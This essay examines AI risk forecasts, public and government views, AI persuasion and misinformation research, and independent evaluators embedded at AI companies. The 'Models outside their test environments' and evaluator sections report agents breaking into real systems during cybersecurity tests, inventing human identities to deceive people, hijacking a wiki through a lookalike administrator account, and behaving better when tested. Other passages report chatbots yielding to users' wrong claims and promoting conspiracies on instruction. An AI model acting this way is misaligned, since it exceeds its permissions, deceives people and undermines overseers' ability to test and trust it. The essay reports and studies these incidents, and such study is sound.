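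Beliefs about how fast AI will progress affect beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is. In the forecasting panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Even when assuming the rapid progress that Christiano expects, the median expert was less alarmed than he is.

Some panellists gave low estimates because they expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A politician could therefore cite a 2% forecast as a reason not to regulate AI, even though the forecaster chose that number because she assumed governments would act.

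The Delphi experts were fairly hopeful about what regulation would achieve. They thought "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. But Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the measures, so each expert could imagine the ones she preferred. The estimates therefore don't show how much the experts disagree about which measures to adopt, and negotiators would have to resolve that disagreement.

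### What the public thinks

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than experts, but not in every way. In the forecasting panel's spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. But the public gave a 35% chance to an AI disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while experts gave it 62%. The public may expect AI to matter less. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an eight, experts who took part in both surveys raised their rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the public's rating rose from 7.18 to 7.25.

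An earlier survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse on risk. It asked 400 American voters and 120 people who had published machine learning papers to rate 18 risks. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and were more in favour of slowing AI down. The two surveys used different experts and different questions, so they do not support a simple claim that the public is more or less afraid than experts. More than half of each group in the 2024 survey wanted international bodies to manage the risks, and few wanted to leave this to technology companies.

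In October 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC reported that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Party differences on this kind of question have been small. In a Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A Gallup survey from the same year found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Pew found a wider gap in trust, with 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusting the US to regulate AI effectively. At least in 2025, Republicans and Democrats differed more over who should deal with AI than over its dangers, whereas on climate change they disagree about the danger itself.

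Concern also varies between countries. Pew surveyed 25 countries and found that half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. A South Korean government would therefore have less public pressure behind it when negotiating a slowdown, though it would also risk less public anger if it joined one.

People can worry about AI in general without believing it will cause a catastrophe. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios based on real incidents. Participants readily recognised failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that began earlier, in how developers had collected data or decided to release a model. Most of the evidence for the worst risks comes from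 that earlier stage.

### What governments say

In 2023, the United States, China and the European Union all signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most advanced AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. Their statements have since diverged, mainly over what to do about the risk.

The American government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 treats AI as a race to win. It warns that the most powerful systems may help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and asks officials to test for these risks. It says much less about AI escaping human control. That September, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the United Nations that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

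China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised the same month, lists weapons and loss of control among the dangers. In July, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The EU has gone furthest in legislating. Its code of practice for the AI Act, also from July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The powers to enforce the act against these developers took effect in August 2026.

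All three texts mention weapons and cyberattacks, so those are the most likely subjects for an agreement. But an official statement commits its maker about as little as a proposal did in the poker-chip experiment. China can warn about losing control of AI while its companies race to build it, and an American official can reject global governance while his colleagues test models for dangerous abilities.

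Governments can also act without settling the larger argument. On 12 June 2026, the American government used its export powers to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The forecasting panel's median expert had just put a 50% chance on a release being restricted in the United States, Britain or the EU by 2030. The order didn't count as restricting a release because the models were already public.

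### Models outside their test environments

During 2026, several developers found that their models had acted in outside systems without permission. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

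Moody (2026) describes two further cases. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, AI agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. They created an account that looked like the administrator's by replacing one letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public.

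Moody thinks calling such agents "rogue" is misleading because the word makes software sound like a person, but he still considers the incidents worrying. People who dispute the word mostly accept the same logs and dates, and disagree about what the behaviour implies for more capable models. An engineer can read Anthropic's cases as a networking mistake she can fix, while someone more worried can read them as a sign that a model will keep pursuing a task after it should have stopped. Both readings fit the facts, but they lead to different precautions.

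### From an employees' letter to three bills

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei had said only that they would want a pause if everyone else agreed to one.

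Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers be required to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. After building a much stronger model, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his position is some way from Christiano's.

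David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were asking for rules that would serve their own interests, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation seems plausible because fixed costs take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance cost every developer $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company making $50 billion and 10% for one making $1 billion. But the proposals would also constrain Anthropic, and a rule can improve safety while benefiting the company that asks for it, as the ozone treaty benefited DuPont.

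Others reject how both sides frame the debate. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) has grown sceptical that AI safety should depend on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent it.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

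| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

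None had become law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Christiano thinks there may be less time than that.

### Why agreement had not become law

The delay could be evidence that shared beliefs matter less than the argument about epistemic harm implies. Rival company leaders, many of their staff and most of the public wanted AI development to slow down, yet no binding federal law followed. But the company leaders had backed pacing only three months earlier. Even when Congress acted quickly, on the ozone layer, it took three years after the first warning to pass a law.

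The people who agreed also weren't the legislators who had to vote on the bills. A Senate bill usually needs 60 of 100 votes, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. Voters in both parties may want rules, but a senator risks little by ignoring them unless they care enough to change their votes over it. Lobbying by companies that oppose the bills makes ignoring voters even easier.

The people who agreed on "pacing" also wanted different things. Christiano wants a pause, Amodei rejects a general one, and the employees had asked for tools to make a slowdown possible. The three bills differ over whether a developer must prove that a model is safe before releasing it or the government must show that it is dangerous. Narrowing the range of forecasts wouldn't settle this dispute over the burden of proof, which also arose at the 1925 conference on leaded petrol.

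Better evidence wouldn't resolve Sacks's objection either, because he doubts the motives of the people giving the warning. If he thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger to keep competitors out, he will see another alarming report from Anthropic as more exaggeration. An exemption for small developers, or a finding from someone with nothing to gain, might do more to answer him.

None of this refutes the premise that people need some shared facts before they can act together, since shared facts could be necessary without being enough. The premise would be more doubtful if Congress passed one of the bills while its members still disagreed about the danger, which is quite possible. A senator worried about cyberattacks and one worried about extinction could both vote to have the government test frontier models without either persuading the other.

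## Does AI make it harder to agree on facts?

AI played no part when seismologists disagreed about nuclear tests, or when Europeans and Americans disagreed about genetically modified crops. The argument about epistemic harm is more urgent if AI makes such disagreements worse. Chatbots could persuade people of falsehoods, fake evidence that is easy to produce could make people distrust genuine evidence, and people who rely on AI for information could adopt its mistakes. Researchers have measured persuasion much better than the effects of fabrication or reliance.

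### Chatbots as advocates

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 AI models about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points.

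A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in two American studies, so the benefit may depend on the kind of conversation.

The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would produce a 26.5-point shift among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to have been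 a by-product of making more claims.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris in 2024 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives somewhat different US figures.) In Canada and Poland, the shift was about ten points. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

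People can come to view a candidate more warmly without voting for them. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in 25 American participants and one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed their voting intention, and that a third of the effect on Americans remained after a month. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also notes that participants had agreed to take part and knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

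The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The advantage came from volume, since a model limited to human speed and message length did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

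So a single conversation does little lasting damage, and the effect of such conversations on public opinion also depends on how many people have them. If one voter in 100 had a conversation that moved her by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.13 points. But the effect would not need to last if a campaign could repeat the conversation just before a vote.

More worryingly, people were very bad at noticing falsehoods, which makes it hard to correct for them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

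### The same method against conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo answered their particular reasons with evidence. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Psychologists had widely thought that evidence could not change such believers' minds.

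In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the study. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers say their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments. The main result is therefore probably sound.

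Later experiments tested what caused the effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time, with 2,193 participants. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI not to use evidence or reasoning. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked equally well when people thought they were talking to an expert instead of an AI.

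In an experiment on economic misconceptions, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot still persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. That could be a serious handicap on AI policy, because someone who shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic has an obvious reason to distrust what its chatbot says about AI risk.

A crisis over AI might begin with very little evidence, as many conspiracy theories do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with a chatbot about the event reduced belief in conspiracies about it by about seven points compared with talking about something else, and worked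 better than reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on advising people to wait for it. Follow-up surveys one to two months later gave mixed results on whether people had become more sceptical of other conspiracies.

None of this makes true claims inherently more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory, and in most versions of the experiment they allowed it to lie.

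| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Change in belief when told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, the exception, usually argued against the theory even when the researchers had told it to argue in favour, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists spreading falsehoods, although most of the models tested did not. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the damage, but people are unlikely to have one outside an experiment.

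Costello and colleagues also asked people to write social media posts about the theory. Debunking changed what people were willing to post far more than promotion did, perhaps because people are more careful in public. This is some reason to think that honest chatbots would have an advantage over dishonest ones.

The third row of the table matters most for disputes over AI policy. Even when restricted to accurate claims, GPT-4o increased belief in theories that were overwhelmingly false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Sarewitz argued that there are enough true facts about nature to support opposing pictures of it. A chatbot can assemble either picture in seconds, and a fact-checker who checked each claim would find little to correct.

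### Fake evidence and fake people

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording of something that never happened. In an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger, deepfake videos convinced nearly half of a representative American sample that a politician had been involved in an invented scandal, but text and audio versions of the same story were about as convincing. When Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain, it left more of them unsure than deceived. Those left unsure trusted news on social media less. Both studies used fakes that are crude by current standards, so newer ones may have a larger effect.

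*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, on whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. These denials won back some support when participants read about the scandal in a written report, but did little when there was video. The liar's dividend is therefore real, but in these experiments it did not depend on deepfakes, because people trusted video enough to disbelieve the politician. That trust may fade as people get used to fakes, which would extend the dividend to recordings, but this is a forecast.

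Fabrication can also target negotiators. In 2025, someone used AI to imitate the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts were unsuccessful. Governments can protect themselves from such impersonation with secure lines and agreed code words, which ordinary voters don't have.

Fake people can mislead by making an opinion look more popular than it is, even if they persuade no one of a false fact. The clearest example, which involved little AI, came in 2017, when the American communications regulator asked for public comments on whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million of them in favour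 of repeal, and a college student had produced 7.7 million against it. The regulator repealed the rules, as its chairman had already planned, so the fake comments probably made no difference to the decision. But they made it much harder to learn from the comments what the public wanted.

AI makes fake comments harder to spot because each one can be different. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, a model several generations old. Reply rates to the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2026) predicts that groups of AI-run accounts will coordinate, adapt to the people they meet and create a false appearance of consensus. There are good reasons to expect this, but nobody has measured such a swarm's effect on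 an election or a law.

In a coordination game, such deception could do harm even if it changed nobody's own view of the danger. Thousands of fake sceptics could lead people who are worried about AI to underestimate how many others are worried too, just as people already seem to underestimate concern about climate change.

### When everyone asks the same source

Chatbots can give people wrong answers even when nobody is trying to mislead them. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots with questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of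 Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

In a larger test in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. This figure is probably too high for current systems, because the broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and the models have improved since.

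Some errors persist after scientists have corrected them. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a study without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

People's mistakes can cancel out in a group. Suppose nine committee members each look up the answer to a yes-or-no question, and each has a 14% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.4% of the time. If they all get the same answer from one chatbot that is also wrong 14% of the time, they will all be wrong 14% of the time. Using different chatbots helps less than it would if the chatbots' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong,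 they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

A shared error would make it easier to agree, at least for a while. If their analysts relied on similar models, two governments might quickly agree on a safety test that misses the danger. The harm would come from agreeing on something false, which is a different problem from the one the argument about epistemic harm describes.

Chatbots can also tell different people different things, because they tend to give in to their users. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) reports a test in which researchers disputed correct answers about climate change. After repeated pressure, all 15 models adopted some of the users' mistakes. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true and another thinks it is 80% likely. If a chatbot gives both the same evidence and each moves ten points towards the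 other, the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 40. If it tells each of them what they want to hear and they each move ten points further apart, the gap grows to 80.

People also judge chatbots' answers by what they already believe. In an online experiment (Wang 2026, *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*), Americans who accepted the scientific consensus on climate change found ChatGPT's answers more credible than those who didn't. If the same is true of AI risk, chatbots will have the least influence on the people who most disagree with them.

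Some researchers expect relying on AI to do harm even when its answers are right. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that people who can get reliable answers have less reason to understand why they are true. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that poorly designed AI agents could erode people's thinking skills, though they also expect well-designed ones to improve collective decisions. Both arguments are about the future, and neither is backed by measurements. Still, they identify a real weakness in a society that relies on AI to check facts, because it may not notice when the AI becomes less reliable.

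### Is the alarm overstated?

Many researchers think that misinformation does much less harm than public debate suggests. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that most people see little of it, and that the few who see a lot already hold strong views and seek it out. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources during the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to Russian influence accounts was also highly concentrated, and they found no measurable relationship between seeing posts from those accounts and changes in attitudes or voting.

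People can also hear a falsehood without believing it. Costello and colleagues report that within a week of the Trump shooting, half of a representative American sample had heard the claim that it was staged, but only 11% believed it.

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce before chatbots, and that the number of people who want them limits their influence. Someone who wants to read that an election was stolen can already find more articles than she has time for. If AI produced ten times as many, she would have no more time to read them, and her neighbour would be no more likely to want to.

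Evidence from the 2024 elections supported the sceptics. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security counted only 27 AI fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no sign that they changed a result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers can count only the fakes they notice, but independent researchers reached similar conclusions.

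Critics reply that the sceptics define misinformation too narrowly. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much different Facebook posts had discouraged Americans from getting Covid-19 vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view, but few people saw them. Posts that were misleading without being false, many of them from mainstream newspapers, reached so many people that their total effect was about 46 times as large. One widely read headline reported, accurately, that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. Studies that count only visits to fake news sites would miss this effect. GPT-4o also produced accurate but misleading content of this kind when researchers told it to use only accurate claims.

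*Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (Ecker et al., 2024) adds that small groups can do serious harm. The people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 were a tiny share of those who believed the election had been stolen. A court can also overturn a result over suspected manipulation without proof that the manipulation changed votes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. The number of votes the campaign had won him remained in dispute.

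The sceptics are convincing about fake news sites and the deepfakes of 2024. Their evidence is weaker on chatbots, because people who use a chatbot for everything else can get a falsehood from it without wanting one. However, even the researchers who measured the largest persuasive effects doubt that many people will sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more for mass persuasion than how persuasive it is.

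The concentration of misinformation among a few people is also less reassuring for AI governance than for elections, because a misinformed 1% of voters rarely decides an election, but a few misinformed senators can hold up a bill.

### The missing link to AI policy

There is little direct evidence that persuasive chatbots, deepfakes or wrong AI answers have changed what anyone believes or decides about AI policy. The main experiments tested views on candidates, domestic policies and conspiracy theories. Legislators replied to emails written by GPT-3 about subjects such as guns and schools, but their replies don't show that they would vote differently.

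The known disagreements about AI also have other explanations. The worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023 started from different assumptions, and Sacks doubts Amodei's motives. Neither dispute seems to have depended on fake videos or misleading chatbots. AI has clearly changed some people's beliefs about AI, including Patel's, by proving theorems rather than by misleading them.

Chatbots pose a particular risk when people ask them about AI regulation, because the companies that make them would have to obey the laws in question. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will defend. A chatbot could do this without saying anything false, by describing a bill's drawbacks in detail and its benefits in a sentence. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to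 unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The change was clumsy enough that users noticed within hours. No similar case involving AI regulation seems to be publicly known, but a subtler change would be harder to detect.

Researchers could test whether AI makes it harder to agree on facts by asking supporters and opponents of an AI bill to estimate its effects, then randomly assigning them to use chatbots from different developers or an ordinary web search. Participants would give new estimates afterwards and again six months later. Most importantly, researchers would check whether supporters' and opponents' estimates had moved closer together, which an average shift in opinion can't show. Congressional staff would be more informative participants than the general public because they brief the legislators who vote on bills. The study would be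 far smaller than the experiments on British politics, which recruited nearly 77,000 people.

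## Who holds the evidence about AI risk, and who disputes it?

The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the evidence about how dangerous it is. Until recently, outside testers usually saw only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that a model might do its worst damage inside the company, where these testers would miss it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on precautions that testers can't assess from the model alone, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model that staff are running. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises that it is being tested.

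Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Companies publish risk reports, but readers can't check much of what is in them. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results.

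### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff had much more direct access to the evidence that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

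METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed applied only to well-specified tasks, and the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to the tests.

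Unreleased models affected this estimate by making it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

But other evidence influenced METR more than the index did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Many sceptics would most want to know about the bottlenecks, because they could stop the acceleration from continuing.

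METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, since much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what it meant.

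There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. However, Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased their findings.

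### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

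Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish without Anthropic's approval. However, the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI announced four evaluators in November: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and those for Apollo and Transluce are much narrower than the terms METR has at Anthropic.

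| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, data and records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of certain sensitive findings | Redaction of confidential information | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

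Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a six-person team will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly.

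Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. Apollo had argued that some of the most severe risks arise from internal use, so Transluce's public report will leave out some of the most important evidence. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

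Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

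Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing about what they had agreed. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

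These arrangements are still better than the one in the 1920s, when Ethyl could veto what the Bureau of Mines published about leaded petrol. If an evaluator can describe what a company withheld, readers at least know how far to trust the result. But OpenAI decides how much Transluce sees and must approve the staff Transluce sends, and no law requires OpenAI to invite any of the four back.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

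Companies have a commercial reason to keep evidence of AI risk secret, and publishing it can also make everyone less safe. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, others can take precautions. But laboratories with advanced projects are more likely to make such discoveries, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up.

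In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the first laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, it loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. Before any news, the rival thinks there is a 22% chance that the laboratory is advanced, so it keeps to its planned pace. If an inspector published every dangerous finding, each one would raise that estimate to 70%. The rival would then expect to gain 7 and lose 6 by speeding up, so it would race because of the warning, even though it believed the warning completely.

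Laboratories that choose whether to publish can anticipate this reaction. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from a rival's pursuit, so it is more likely to keep quiet. The outcome also depends on what the laboratory gains from publishing:

| | Gain of 4 | Gain of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that publish one | 28% | 50% |
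| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 61% | 100% |

A warning lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points because people take precautions, but a rival that speeds up raises it by four. The average warning therefore makes an accident about 0.6 points less likely when the gain is 4, but one point more likely when the gain is 7.

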